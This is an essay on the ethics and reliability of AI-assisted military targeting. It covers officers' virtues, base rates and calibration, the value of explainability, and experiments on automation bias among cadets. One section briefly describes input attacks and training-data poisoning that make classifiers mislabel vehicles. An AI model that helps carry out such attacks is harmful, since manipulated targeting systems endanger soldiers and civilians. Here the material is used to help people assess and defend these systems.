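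An officer also needs humility about her own judgement and the machine's. If she has too little confidence in herself, she will accept whatever the system recommends, and if she has too much, she will dismiss warnings that are better founded than her hunches. Wood and Rebera list intellectual humility alongside algorithmic literacy and epistemic courage (roughly, the courage to form and defend one's own judgement), and relate all three to Vallor's *technomoral virtues*, the traits people need to live well with new technologies. An officer with these virtues would know roughly where the system goes wrong and trust it less there. Devitt's *Bad, Mad, and Cooked* (2022) warns that chatbots make this harder. People more readily accept information that is easy to process, whatever the limits of the system that produced it, so a fluent summary may get less scrutiny than a clumsy one.

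Wood and Rebera suggest that an officer can get to know an opaque system as a handler gets to know a dog, by learning the signs that it is near the limit of what it can do. The comparison may not hold for targeting, because a handler soon learns whether the dog was right, while the major may never learn who was in the van. Her growing familiarity with the system could then easily turn into misplaced trust. Developers may also retrain the system every few months, and then she has to get to know a different one.

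She needs moral courage to halt the queue or overrule the system when doing so may anger a superior or turn out to be a mistake. Suppose she finds that three of the first ten targets rest on a single old report. A timid officer would carry on, and an obstinate one would reject sound recommendations as well to prove that she could. Biggar gives the example of Horatio Nelson, who broke the letter of Admiral Jervis's orders at the Battle of Cape St Vincent in 1797 but kept to their spirit. The British won, which presumably made Jervis more forgiving. When another captain complained, Jervis is said to have replied that he would forgive him too if he ever committed such a breach.

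Some philosophers doubt that people who fight from a desk can have martial courage. Sparrow argued in 2013 that drone pilots have little chance to develop courage, honour or loyalty, because they face no physical danger. Chapa, then a US Air Force captain, replied in *The Virtuous Drone Pilot* (2014) that they risk psychological harm, and that they are physically safe only while the enemy cannot reach their bases. He argued that soldiers and civilians exercise the same virtue of courage in different circumstances. The philosopher Jesse Kirkpatrick also wanted to count psychological and moral risks. In *Martial and moral courage in teleoperated warfare*, a commentary on Kirkpatrick, Sparrow credits him with the most thorough attempt to show that drone operators can display martial courage, but still holds that the absence of physical risk makes a difference. Sparrow worries that a drone pilot's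 courage would then be no different from an armed police officer's, and Biggar asks why it should differ.

The dispute matters if a government is deciding who gets a medal, but less to the major, who needs to be able to refuse, whatever kind of courage that takes. Rebera and Wood cite Norman Dixon, a psychologist and Second World War lieutenant, who thought that most men fear disgrace more than death or injury. If Dixon was right, many officers may find it harder to disappoint a general than to go on patrol.

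Chapa, by then a lieutenant colonel, returned to the subject in a 2022 book, *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* Kuennen's (2023) review, which has the same title, explains his idea of a *judgment gap*, the distance between the point where someone applies judgement and its effects. Drone crews may be 7,000 miles from a target, but they watch it almost in real time and make the final decision to fire, so their judgement gap is small. Chapa describes crews who refused doubtful requests from troops on the ground or from an operations centre. He is a former drone pilot, and Kuennen says the book often reads as a defence of drone crews, so the stories he chose show that crews can push back but not how often they do. Chapa also expects AI to widen the gap. The people who labelled training data and set thresholds applied much of the judgement behind the major's queue months before she saw it, and she cannot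 argue with them while she is working through it.

Restraint and mercy are the virtues of not using force that one is entitled to use. An officer who lacks them is cruel or indifferent, while one who is too lenient lets an enemy regroup and kill somebody else. Rebera and Wood argue that there is no honour in sparing soldiers who are fleeing to fight again. Sparrow doubts that a screen can convey enough of a person's humanity to arouse compassion. Biggar thinks that seeing an enemy may be enough, and that people who are safe can hold back at less risk to themselves.

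Rebera and Wood support Biggar's view with a case from 2023. Ukrainian drone pilots had been hunting Ruslan Anitin, a Russian conscript, along his trench until he came out with his hands up and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but held back while officers of their brigade conferred. The officers ordered them to take him prisoner, and a drone guided him to the Ukrainian lines. One pilot said afterwards that he had felt sorry for Anitin, although Anitin was an enemy. The story shows that mercy is possible through a camera, but the pilots' mercy depended on watching a man's gestures. If the major's screen shows a map reference and a confidence score, she can't see a person to feel sorry for until she asks for the video. Rebera and Wood want armed forces to find more such stories, since soldiers learn virtues partly from examples. Syse and Cook (2023), in *Robotic Virtue, Military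 Ethics Education, and the Need for Proper Storytellers*, go further and count good storytelling as a virtue that an AI-driven force will need alongside prudence.

The last of the six is readiness to take responsibility for the result. Filler opens his chapter with Admiral Hyman Rickover's 1961 testimony that a person who delegates responsibility still has it. For the major, this means reading the damage reports on strikes she approved, correcting the record when it is wrong and telling an inquiry what she did and did not check. Devitt calls this virtue *moral engagement* and places it between two extremes. One is moral disengagement, in which an officer lacks a sense of responsibility for what happens. The other is *moral injury*, the lasting distress of people who believe they have done or been part of something wrong. Such people take on more responsibility than is reasonable for one member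 of a large organisation.

Moral injury is an odd thing to call a vice, because people suffer it and may have done nothing to deserve it. *A Taste of Armageddon*, an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, makes the classification easier to understand by treating moral injury as a deterioration of character that just institutions have a duty to prevent. Devitt's scheme would be clearer if the vice were the exaggerated sense of responsibility and moral injury were a possible result.

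Devitt suggests that software could help officers to stay near the mean, for example by limiting how many seconds of disturbing footage each person sees or by sharing the footage among a team, but it was footage that saved Anitin. *Empathy's Role in Military Meaning* acknowledges a similar difficulty. Empathy can protect soldiers from moral injury by preparing them for the moral realities of war, but it can also contribute to that injury. Devitt leaves each country to decide how much its operators should see. She cites a 2019 US Air Force study that found post-traumatic stress disorder in about 6 per cent of remote pilots. That is a serious rate, but most remote pilots see the results of what they do without developing the disorder, so protecting officers probably doesn't require hiding the results from all of them.

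### Wood and Rebera on judgement as a finite resource

Honesty and humility are central to Wood and Rebera's rule that officers should, by default, avoid opaque systems. Such systems can behave unpredictably and are harder to control, and an officer who foresees that and uses one anyway may be negligent. Unless an opaque system clearly improves results, simplifies the work or saves effort, she should use a conventional program whose rules people can inspect, or do the job without software.

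Wood and Rebera explain when an officer may depart from this default by treating judgement as a resource that is limited at any time. Decisions, fatigue, overload and emotional stress deplete it, and rest restores it. A veteran uses little of it on a decision that would exhaust a novice. Weaknesses of character make decisions more draining, since an officer who cannot be honest with herself has to work harder to reach a sound view. When her judgement runs low, she starts to miss information and take dangerous actions, often without noticing.

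An officer should therefore consider using an opaque system if, without it, she would exhaust the judgement she needs for her present tasks and could not recover enough before the next ones. Even then, Wood and Rebera want her to look first for conventional software, subordinates who can share the work, or a quick way to learn more about the system. If she does not understand roughly what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be, she should not use it. If she understands it partially, she may use it on cautious settings and within tight limits of place and time. If she is merely tired, she should put off the decision until she has rested. If she lacks the honesty or courage to assess herself, her superior should take the decision away from her.

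The paper's main example is a commander who faces an enemy that has not attacked but is mobilising large numbers of aircraft and ground units, some of them unmanned. She can handle the present threat, but she believes that if the enemy opens another front or starts sabotage behind her lines, she will no longer be able to make all the necessary judgements. Her conventional software does not save enough effort, and everyone above and below her is equally stretched. If she carries on alone, small lapses may go unnoticed and add up to large mistakes and deaths.

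Wood and Rebera describe three ways she might hand over work. She could have an opaque system do part of the intelligence analysis for the whole theatre. She could let a narrower system launch interceptors when certain triggers are met. Or she could delegate everything from detection to firing, but only against incoming missiles and drones. Each option saves a different amount of her judgement, and choosing between them uses some up. They argue that she can't settle the choice with a general rule, because it depends on how much judgement she has left. Institutional rules are still useful as a check, since a large difference between the rule and her instinct should make her think again.

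The example is persuasive, especially for missile defence, where the targets are machines and a person may be too slow. Approving strikes on people is a harder case. Checking the output of an opaque system also takes judgement, and Devitt notes that a system's misperceptions add to the load on whoever must catch them. The major might hand over the analysis of her forty targets and find checking the results as tiring as doing the work herself. If she stopped checking, she would save effort but give up the judgement that Wood and Rebera want to protect.

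Wood and Rebera offer no measurements for their account, and an officer has to estimate how much judgement she has left while that judgement is running out. Fatigue certainly matters, as the Royal Navy found in the 1940s when its radar operators missed more signals the longer their watches lasted. No gauge of remaining judgement exists, but Wood and Rebera imagine one that runs from 100 to 0. They conclude that an officer who has delegated tasks should end the day close to 0, since otherwise she delegated more than she needed to. This seems wrong, because the commander in their example cannot know in advance whether the enemy will open another front. She needs to keep some judgement in reserve for a late attack, and having it left over when no attack comes does not mean she delegated too much.

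A more serious difficulty is that the exception could make the default against opaque systems meaningless. An officer's workload depends largely on the pace her superiors choose. In a force that works at the pace of the American campaign against Iran, nearly every officer who approves strikes will be able to say truthfully that she would be overwhelmed without the software. She will satisfy Wood and Rebera's condition every day, so the default will never apply. Wood and Rebera do say that senior commanders decide about deployment with only a general knowledge of the systems and units involved, but they would do better to apply their test at that level first, by asking whether the force needs to work at a speed that leaves no one able to exercise judgement.

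### Doubts about relying on character

Some philosophers, including John Doris, deny that most people have the stable traits Aristotle described, and think that circumstances explain conduct better. They often cite a 1973 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson, in which theology students on their way to give a short talk passed a man slumped and groaning in a doorway. Of the students who thought they were late, 10 per cent stopped to help, compared with 63 per cent of those who thought they had time to spare. Some were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, but that made no significant difference. If believing they were a few minutes late made theology students less likely to help, it is reasonable to worry about how time pressure affects a major with forty targets to clear by dawn.

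A defender of virtue can reply that the experiment observed only forty students, once each, whereas a virtue is a pattern over years. Aristotle also thought full virtue was an achievement, so its absence in many students would not have surprised him. These replies protect the theory but are little help to an armed force that has to fill its posts with ordinary officers. A more useful reply is to accept that situations affect conduct and to treat attention to them as part of an officer's virtue. Devitt argues that virtuous conduct is more likely when the setting for decisions is well designed. An officer who knows how hurry affects people can ask for a later deadline or insist that a colleague confirm her doubtful cases, and a good commander will agree. The objection does succeed against any force that keeps raising the pace and expects good character to compensate.

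Another objection is that auditors can check whether an officer followed a rule but cannot see her character. Schulzke argued in 2016 that rules are more transparent than virtues, and so make it easier to coordinate soldiers and judge their conduct afterwards. Rebera and Wood reply that a rule is transparent only in easy cases, where it is also fairly obvious what a good officer would do. In hard cases people have to interpret the rule, and their interpretations are no easier to inspect than a judgement of character. Rebera and Wood also accuse Schulzke of a double standard. An auditor who only wants to know what an officer did can compare it with what a virtuous officer would have done. An auditor who wants to know her motives will find them equally hard to discover whether or not she was following a rule.

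They are right about motives, but they underrate simple rules. If an order requires two people to confirm each target from separate sources, a reviewer can check a log to see whether they did. No comparable log exists for an officer's humility. Toms accepts that an outsider cannot know for certain whether someone is virtuous, since people smile while giving presents they resent, and that people deceive even themselves. But she thinks a record of good conduct is a workable sign of virtue. Armies choose whom to promote in roughly this way, though the record's reliability depends on the superiors who write it.

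Devitt proposes a more systematic approach, which would add questions to an established interview method for studying how people decide. Interviewers would ask operators when they felt responsible, free to apply their own considerations and capable of making the decision, and what affected those feelings. The answers could not certify anybody's virtue, because an officer who wants a good report will say she felt responsible throughout. They are more useful for evaluating the workstation. If eight of ten officers say they stopped feeling free to disagree once the system had displayed its ranking, the force should change the display before using the system in war.

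Focusing on character can also make it easier to blame individuals for what institutions do. Devitt's chapter centres on this danger and draws on the work of the political scientist Neta Crawford. When soldiers kill civilians, armies tend to blame a few "bad apples", who meant to do it, or "mad apples", who broke down under stress. Crawford argues that many of these deaths result from rules of engagement, standard procedures and the choice of weapons, and that armies wrongly count them as accidents. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good people whose institution puts them in a position where they can hardly make good decisions, and who then take the blame or blame themselves.

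Devitt's main example is civilian. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software repeatedly reclassified her. Uber had reduced the sensitivity of the safety settings because they distracted the drivers, and in 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The lone driver was looking at her phone. She faced legal liability, and nobody at Uber did. Devitt accepts that the driver could have prevented the death by watching the road, but points to decades of research showing that people monitoring a reliable machine stop paying attention. Urging the driver to be more diligent might have helped a little, but a second person in the car would probably have helped more.

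Wood and Rebera reply that they mean virtue to work alongside technical and institutional safeguards. They borrow the "Swiss cheese" model from safety engineering, in which every layer of protection has holes and the aim is to keep the holes from lining up. They also make superiors responsible for knowing which subordinates they can trust with a system and for withdrawing it from the others. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice it depends on whether a force examines the character of its senior people as closely as that of its majors. If the general's deadline left the major without the knowledge and control that responsibility requires, an inquiry should look for a failure of honesty or restraint that was probably the general's.

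## Technical tests of AI systems and what officers must know

Wood and Rebera would let an officer use an opaque system only if she understands roughly what mistakes it might make. For that, she has to know how such systems tend to fail and what to ask the people who build and test them, because being honest about her own limits is not enough.

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began trying out AI for targeting in 2020, and its commander, Lieutenant General Michael Kurilla, asked, "How do I trust this system?" *Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023), a US Army War College study of the corps's exercises, treats his question as one about professional expertise. A commander trusts a human targeting team because she knows what its members can do and can hold them to account. If the team relies on AI, somebody must also know how to look after the data, measure the software's performance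 and protect it from interference.

### Error rates and base rates

A classifier is a program that sorts objects into kinds, such as military vehicles and everything else. Its *sensitivity* is the share of military vehicles that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other objects that it does not flag. Even if a classifier scores 95 per cent on both, fewer than 19 in 20 of the objects it flags will be military vehicles when most of the objects it sorts are something else.

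Suppose a supplier correctly reports that its AI system flags 95 per cent of military vehicles and 5 per cent of other objects. An officer uses it to search an area containing 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military vehicles. The system flags 95 of the vehicles and misses five. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900 objects, such as farm lorries and buses. Only 16 per cent of the 590 flags are right, because that share depends on the *base rate* as well as on the supplier's figures. The base rate is the proportion of objects that are military vehicles, which here is one in a hundred.

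A human reviewer can improve the result. The table assumes that the reviewer never throws out a real target, which is generous.

| Review | Real targets left | False flags left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Reviewer rejects 40% of false flags | 95 | 297 | 24% |
| Reviewer rejects 80% of false flags | 95 | 99 | 49% |

Even the better reviewer forwards a list that is about half wrong. Reviewing all 590 flags takes 3.3 hours at 20 seconds each and 49 hours at five minutes each. An officer with one night has time only for the 20-second reviews, which will probably catch fewer errors. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (August 2026) relays Project Maven's claim that it has raised the pace to 5,000 targets in a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 417 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for 52 officers.

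The base rate also changes during a war. If the force destroys 90 of the 100 vehicles and searches the area again, the classifier will flag nine or ten of the remaining vehicles and, as before, nearly 500 other objects. Fewer than one flag in 50 will then be correct, even though the software is the same.

Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of the Indian Army staff, told a conference in New Delhi that even if a system were 90 per cent accurate, the other 10 per cent would be "too dangerous to be allowed to operate automatically", The New Indian Express reports. The danger may be greater than he described, because most of a system's flags can be wrong even at that accuracy. In a search for 100 targets among 10,000 candidates, a system with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity would produce 90 correct flags and 990 wrong ones.

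A single accuracy figure can also hide which errors a system makes. Pfaff and colleagues imagine a set of 90 tanks and 10 self-propelled guns. A program that calls everything a tank is 90 per cent accurate, and so is one that correctly identifies 80 of the tanks and all 10 guns. The first program would be useless to a commander worried mainly about the guns. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) puts Maven's rate of correct identification at roughly 60 per cent, citing Pentagon data. Human analysts of the XVIII Airborne Corps managed 84 per cent. These figures do not show whether Maven mostly missed vehicles or mostly flagged the wrong things, and Palantir may have improved it since.

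An officer should ask how many of the targets the system has flagged in areas like hers at this stage of the war were real, and how many real targets it missed.

### Unfamiliar conditions and missing facts

Developers train an image classifier by giving an algorithm pictures that people have labelled, from which it works out which patterns of pixels go with which label. The classifier then works on new pictures that resemble the old ones. Pfaff and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained only on pictures of tanks in the desert, which will probably make mistakes about a tank partly covered in snow. Maven's training data also came largely from deserts, and its success rate fell elsewhere.

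An enemy creates unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. His figure is an estimate, not the result of a controlled test, but he has little commercial reason to understate what such systems can do.

The War College study recommends that developers give officers a *model card*, a short standard document stating what a model is for, which data its developers used and where nobody should rely on it. The study's sample card, for a model that identifies tracked vehicles in satellite images, rules out images too coarse to show details smaller than 0.75 metres. It also warns that the training images did not include one adversary's newest tanks and that the developers did not train the model to tell friendly vehicles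 from enemy ones. An officer would need to know about this last limit before a battle in which both sides use tracked vehicles.

But an officer could easily miss a weakness in the sample card. The test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures. Although the developers kept the two groups apart, the test mainly shows how the model performs on similar pictures, and is weak evidence of how it would perform in a forest in winter. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. If she is right, officers will sometimes use a system in conditions for which nobody can give them a reliable error rate. They should at least ask where, when and against what kind of concealment the system was tested, and how today's conditions differ.

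Shinghal proposes a broader question, "What does the system not know?" In his example, a sensor detects movement in an area where only enemy troops are supposed to be, and the system recommends a strike. The system has no information about a civilian evacuation under way there. A commander who pauses to ask the question may prevent a disaster. The sensor's error rate would not warn the commander, because the sensor correctly detected movement.

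The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 may have involved a similar failure. According to Military Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the military had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. The Pentagon has not published its findings, and it is unclear whether AI played any part.

Shinghal's question is hard to answer because nobody can list everything that a system lacks. An officer can make it easier by asking how old the newest source is, who in the area has information that never reaches the system (an aid agency, for example), and what assumption turned "movement" into "enemy".

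### Confidence scores

Many classifiers attach a score to each label, such as "tank, 80 per cent". The score is *calibrated* if about 80 of every 100 objects with that label and score are tanks. On the War College's sample card, scores from 55 to just under 80 per cent count as "likely" and those of 95 or more as "almost certainly", while the model gives no label below 45. Intelligence officers already know these terms, so they can use the scores more easily, but they are also more likely to trust scores that nobody has checked.

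A classifier that is well calibrated in a test may be badly calibrated in the field. If half the objects in a test were military vehicles, 95 per cent of the flags from the classifier in the worked example would be right, and its developers could honestly give those flags a score of 95 per cent. In the officer's area, where military vehicles are much rarer, only 16 per cent of the flags would be right, so the score would be far too high even if each picture looked exactly like those in the test.

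This matters a great deal for a control system that Pfaff and colleagues propose. The commander would turn a dial to set how much risk she accepts. A controller would then determine how closely people supervise, using nine rules that cover each combination of three levels of risk tolerance and three levels of the model's confidence. People would verify every step if both were low, and the software would do everything up to a leader's final review if both were high.

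The dial is useful because it makes the commander decide how much risk to take and leaves a record of her choice. She might set it low in a crowded city and higher when enemy forces are about to overrun her troops in open country. But if the scores are too high, the controller will reduce human checking where it is most needed. Pfaff and colleagues say that a dependable model gives lower scores when the data no longer resemble its training examples. Testers must confirm that a particular model does this, because a classifier can give a high score to something unlike anything in its training data.

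An officer should ask whether about 80 in 100 of the objects that scored 80 per cent in similar places turned out to be what the label said. She should also ask to see the second most likely label. Pfaff and colleagues suggest a display such as "80 percent tank; 10 percent school bus", which might make her look again even though 80 per cent is within the risk she has accepted.

### Small changes in the input

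Chapa, the former drone pilot who wrote about judgement gaps, testified in September 2026 before Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, whose *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists him as a research fellow at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Military Times reports that he wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular environment and whether anybody can audit its decisions afterwards, rather than concentrate only on how autonomous it is. He explained that statistical systems can fail differently from traditional software, for instance by producing a very different output after a fairly small change in the input.

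Traditional programs can also change their output suddenly. A rule that treats anything faster than 300 knots as a missile gives different answers at 299 and 301 knots. An engineer can find that threshold in the program and warn the operators about it, but nobody can find a neural network's boundary between "tank" and "truck" that way.

An enemy can look for such boundaries. Pfaff and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small piece of tape on a stop sign led self-driving cars to read it as a speed sign, and others in which changes too small for people to see led programs to mistake pandas for monkeys. They think it would not be difficult for an enemy to alter a tank's appearance so that a model labels it a truck. They call this an input attack. In a poisoning attack, the enemy instead tampers with the training data, perhaps so that the model ignores one type of vehicle.

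These demonstrations show that the weakness exists, but not how often it would cause errors in war. An enemy may not have access to the model, and a real vehicle moves, gets dirty and appears from many angles. Officers should still expect an enemy to try to exploit the weakness. They can ask who has tried to fool the system, and whether its label stays the same from another angle or with another kind of sensor. Pfaff and colleagues also suggest running several models at once and treating disagreement as a warning. Agreement is less reassuring if the models were trained on the same pictures, because they may make the same mistakes.

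### Fluent text and plausible plans

A language model produces text by predicting likely words, so its false statements can be as fluent as its true ones. On HalluLens, a benchmark cited in War on the Rocks, advanced models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual questions. They invented answers up to 94 per cent of the time when asked about things that do not exist. A staff officer who gets the name of an enemy brigade wrong might therefore receive a confident description of a brigade that does not exist.

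HalluLens does not measure how often a military chatbot with access to approved documents makes such mistakes, and newer models may do better. But the range from 27 to 85 per cent is a good reason not to assume that one model is as reliable as another. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt advanced models within 30 days of release, so an officer may be using a different model from the one that testers examined. She needs to ask which version wrote the text and whether anyone has tested that version on this kind of work.

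For each important claim, she should also ask which source supports it and whether anyone on her staff has opened that source. In spring 2026, American planners had already started work in response to the false report about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear components. If two summaries rest on the same message, their agreement adds no support for the claim.

When a model drafts a plan or predicts what an enemy will do, an officer may have no source to check. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that tests of reliability suit programs that identify vehicles but not programs that recommend what to do under uncertainty. He borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which do not. Whether an object is a tank is a puzzle, and an officer can in principle go and look. A commander cannot check a plan that way, because the best available plan may still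 fail and a worse one may succeed by coincidence.

Pfaff wants commanders to judge whether the people and machines together fit the situation, which means considering whether staff working with software notice the relevant facts, explain them plausibly and revise those explanations as conditions change. This describes good staff work sensibly, but he gives no way to measure fit, and a commander may discover that it was poor only after acting. He also compares staff to predators, which need to catch only enough prey to survive, but the comparison is limited because a failed chase harms the predator itself, while a bad plan may kill people other than those who made it.

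Still, a commander can draw better questions from his argument than "How accurate is it?" She can ask what the plan assumes about the enemy, what her staff would expect to see if that assumption were false, and whether anyone has worked out a serious alternative without the software.

### Reconstructing a recommendation

After a strike on the wrong building, investigators will want to know why the system recommended it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, contrasts machine learning with the older software in automated weapons, which also caused tragic accidents but whose logic people could follow afterwards. Chapa told the commission that investigators may struggle to reconstruct how a complex system arrived at a recommendation.

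Good records solve part of this problem. On the War College's sample card, each detected object gets an identifying number, which the system stores with the place, time, label, confidence score and the analyst's approval or rejection. If the object becomes a target, it keeps that number. An inquiry could then find out what the analyst saw and who approved it, though not why the network gave the picture that score. This would often be enough. In the flour store case, such a log would have shown the merged records.

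Before relying on a system, an officer should ask whether it will keep the inputs, the model version, the scores and the options it ranked lower, and for how long, because nobody can create these records after the event.

### What explainable AI can add

Explainable AI is meant to make the reasons for an output visible as well. Schraagen (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, takes explainability to mean a system's capacity to "produce details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". The model on the War College's sample card would highlight the parts of a picture that most raised or lowered its confidence. An analyst has some reason to accept the label "tank" if the highlight falls on a gun barrel, but if it falls on the tracks in the mud behind the vehicle, she should suspect that the model has learned to recognise churned ground.

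Pfaff and colleagues think explainability is probably more important than accuracy in life-and-death targeting, because it lets commanders assess risks and adjust their controls as conditions change. This claim seems too strong. If a system gave clear explanations but 495 of its 590 flags were wrong, the officer would still have to review all 590. At ten seconds each, this would take another hour and 38 minutes.

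Explanations are worth that time if they help reviewers to catch mistakes. In the worked example, a reviewer who rejected 80 per cent of false flags instead of 40 per cent would raise the share of accepted flags that are correct from 24 to 49 per cent. An armed force could test whether highlights help by showing some reviewers the pictures with highlights and others the pictures alone, then comparing how many false flags and how many real targets each group rejects. A survey of whether reviewers like the highlights would not show this, because an explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

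A highlight also shows where the model found its evidence, but people still have to guess what it detected there. The highlight can be wrong because it comes from a simplified analysis of a very complicated calculation. A language model's account of its own reasons is even less reliable, because the model generates it the same way as any other text.

Shinghal wants the "black box" of military AI to become a "glass box". In his evacuation example, a glass box would let the commander see that the system had treated all movement in the area as enemy movement, and question that assumption. But the commander would still have to learn about the evacuation from someone else.

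### What officers must know themselves

According to Pfaff and colleagues, the knowledge needed to use AI is part of the Army's professional expertise. They divide that expertise into technical knowledge, the development of people, ethics, and the political relations between the Army and the society it serves. AI affects all four, since the Army has to understand how a system errs, train and keep people who can manage it, decide what risk to civilians is acceptable, and be honest with the public about what the technology can do. They warn that the profession may lose some of its autonomy and some of the public's trust because most AI expertise is in companies and universities.

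They compare the officer with a doctor who uses AI for diagnosis. The patient has to trust that the doctor can assess the machine's performance, but the doctor presumably doesn't need to be able to build it. They also note that an air force can be effective even though most of its members cannot fly, but they think nearly everyone in the armed forces will need some knowledge of AI and data. Shinghal asks more of commanders, whom he wants to become "technocrats" who understand what data a system uses and how it turns that data into a recommendation.

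Few commanders could do that for every system they use, and they probably don't need to. Specialists can measure error rates, check calibration, try to fool the model and notice when its performance declines. Pfaff and colleagues recommend creating a technology corps to supply units with these specialists, and keeping better records of which soldiers have the skills. In the worked example, the specialist can supply only the two figures of 95 per cent. The officer and her intelligence staff have to estimate that about one object in a hundred in this area is a military vehicle. If she can't combine that estimate with the specialist's figures, she will overestimate the reliability of each flag nearly sixfold, however good the specialist's work was.

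The arithmetic takes a few minutes to learn. An officer also has to know what people in the area are doing, how much time her staff has for checking and how bad each kind of mistake would be, which no engineer at headquarters can know for her. So she should be able to question a specialist's answer and recognise when it doesn't apply to her situation. An officer who approves strikes needs more technical knowledge than one who uses a chatbot to draft leave rosters. Chapa's proposal to the commission reflects this, since he asked for more AI education across the armed forces and specialised training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems.

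Officers may get little help from training or specialists. Emelia Probasco, a former US Navy fire control officer, wants soldiers who make lethal decisions with Maven to train on it as they would on a weapon. According to Hvylya, she observed that operators of older automated weapons spent weeks learning how those systems fail. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, from the U.S. Army, describes an eight-hour course for Maven operators. Specialists are also becoming scarcer in the Pentagon office that should test systems independently. Tom's Hardware cites a Brennan Center for Justice finding that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, halved the staff of its operational testing office.

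Technical education cannot make up for tests that nobody has done. If an officer asks how often a system's flags are right and nobody can tell her, she should use the system only where her staff can check each result independently, and tell her superiors that the figure is missing. They could start measuring it by comparing what the system recommended with what was there. At the hearing where Chapa testified, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called for such reviews and asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

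## Experiments and surveys on officers' trust in AI advice

An officer may know how often an AI system is wrong and still give that too little weight when it makes a recommendation. Researchers test this by asking people for a judgement, showing them advice from a machine or a person, and then asking for a final decision. They have to include some wrong advice, because accepting correct advice is not a mistake.

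Such an experiment has four possible outcomes. People can follow good advice or reject bad advice, and an armed force wants both. If they follow bad advice despite evidence against it, they show automation bias. If they reject good advice because they would rather rely on their own judgement, they show *algorithm aversion*. The colonel who struck the flour store followed bad advice, but she did not show automation bias, because she could not have found the evidence against it in fifteen minutes.

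Rejecting good advice can also kill people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. An officer who dismisses a sound warning that a building is a school can be as much at fault as one who accepts a false report that it is a barracks.

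### Whether cadets follow wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets of the US Military Academy at West Point, who become second lieutenants in the Army when they graduate. The director of their compulsory international relations course had invited 529 cadets to take part. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 respondents to a 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. That survey covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, and Horowitz and Kahn published it in 2024.

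Both groups had to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings, its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained for these conditions or still in testing. The table gives the share of rounds in which people changed their answer.

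| Adviser | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Either, described as extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Either, described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The paper's summary statistics give higher overall switching rates, 14 per cent for the cadets and 23 per cent for the public, so the exact rates are uncertain. In both sets of figures, the cadets switched about 40 per cent less often than the public. Neither group treated the algorithm very differently from the human analyst. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public hardly responded to that information.

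To find out who had followed bad advice, Kahn and colleagues looked at the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the algorithm's answer. They estimate that when the algorithm was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice-round scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so their true rate could plausibly be about 4 to 12 per cent, but even the top of that range is below the estimate for the public.

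Kahn and colleagues suggest that the academy's training may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. All cadets learn about military technology and making decisions with AI, and they scored much higher than the public on questions about AI. But being in the West Point group was the only factor measured that predicted who followed wrong advice. People who knew more about AI, or trusted it less, were not detectably better at resisting wrong advice. If lessons about AI had protected the cadets, the better-informed people in both groups should have made fewer errors. The cadets may instead have learned to stick to a decision, or the academy may select people who do.

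The groups differed in other ways. The public answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools, and lived in nine countries with different attitudes to technology. In the practice rounds, they identified only 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so some of the public's switching may have been sensible. Adjusting for practice scores removes part of this problem, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

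Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets' trust as better calibrated, meaning it matches a system's real accuracy more closely. The experiment can't quite show this, because the advisers described as extensively tested were wrong as often as the others. The cadets had no way to know that, and in a real unit they would be right to give a tested system more weight. They did show a readiness to believe a description of the testing. If a headquarters exaggerates how well it has tested a system, officers with this otherwise good habit will trust the system too much.

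### Unwarranted rejection

Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected the algorithm's correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier rounds, and the public did so in 45.1 per cent. They infer that whatever made cadets less prone to automation bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice. If so, an armed force would need separate training for automation bias and for the rejection of correct advice.

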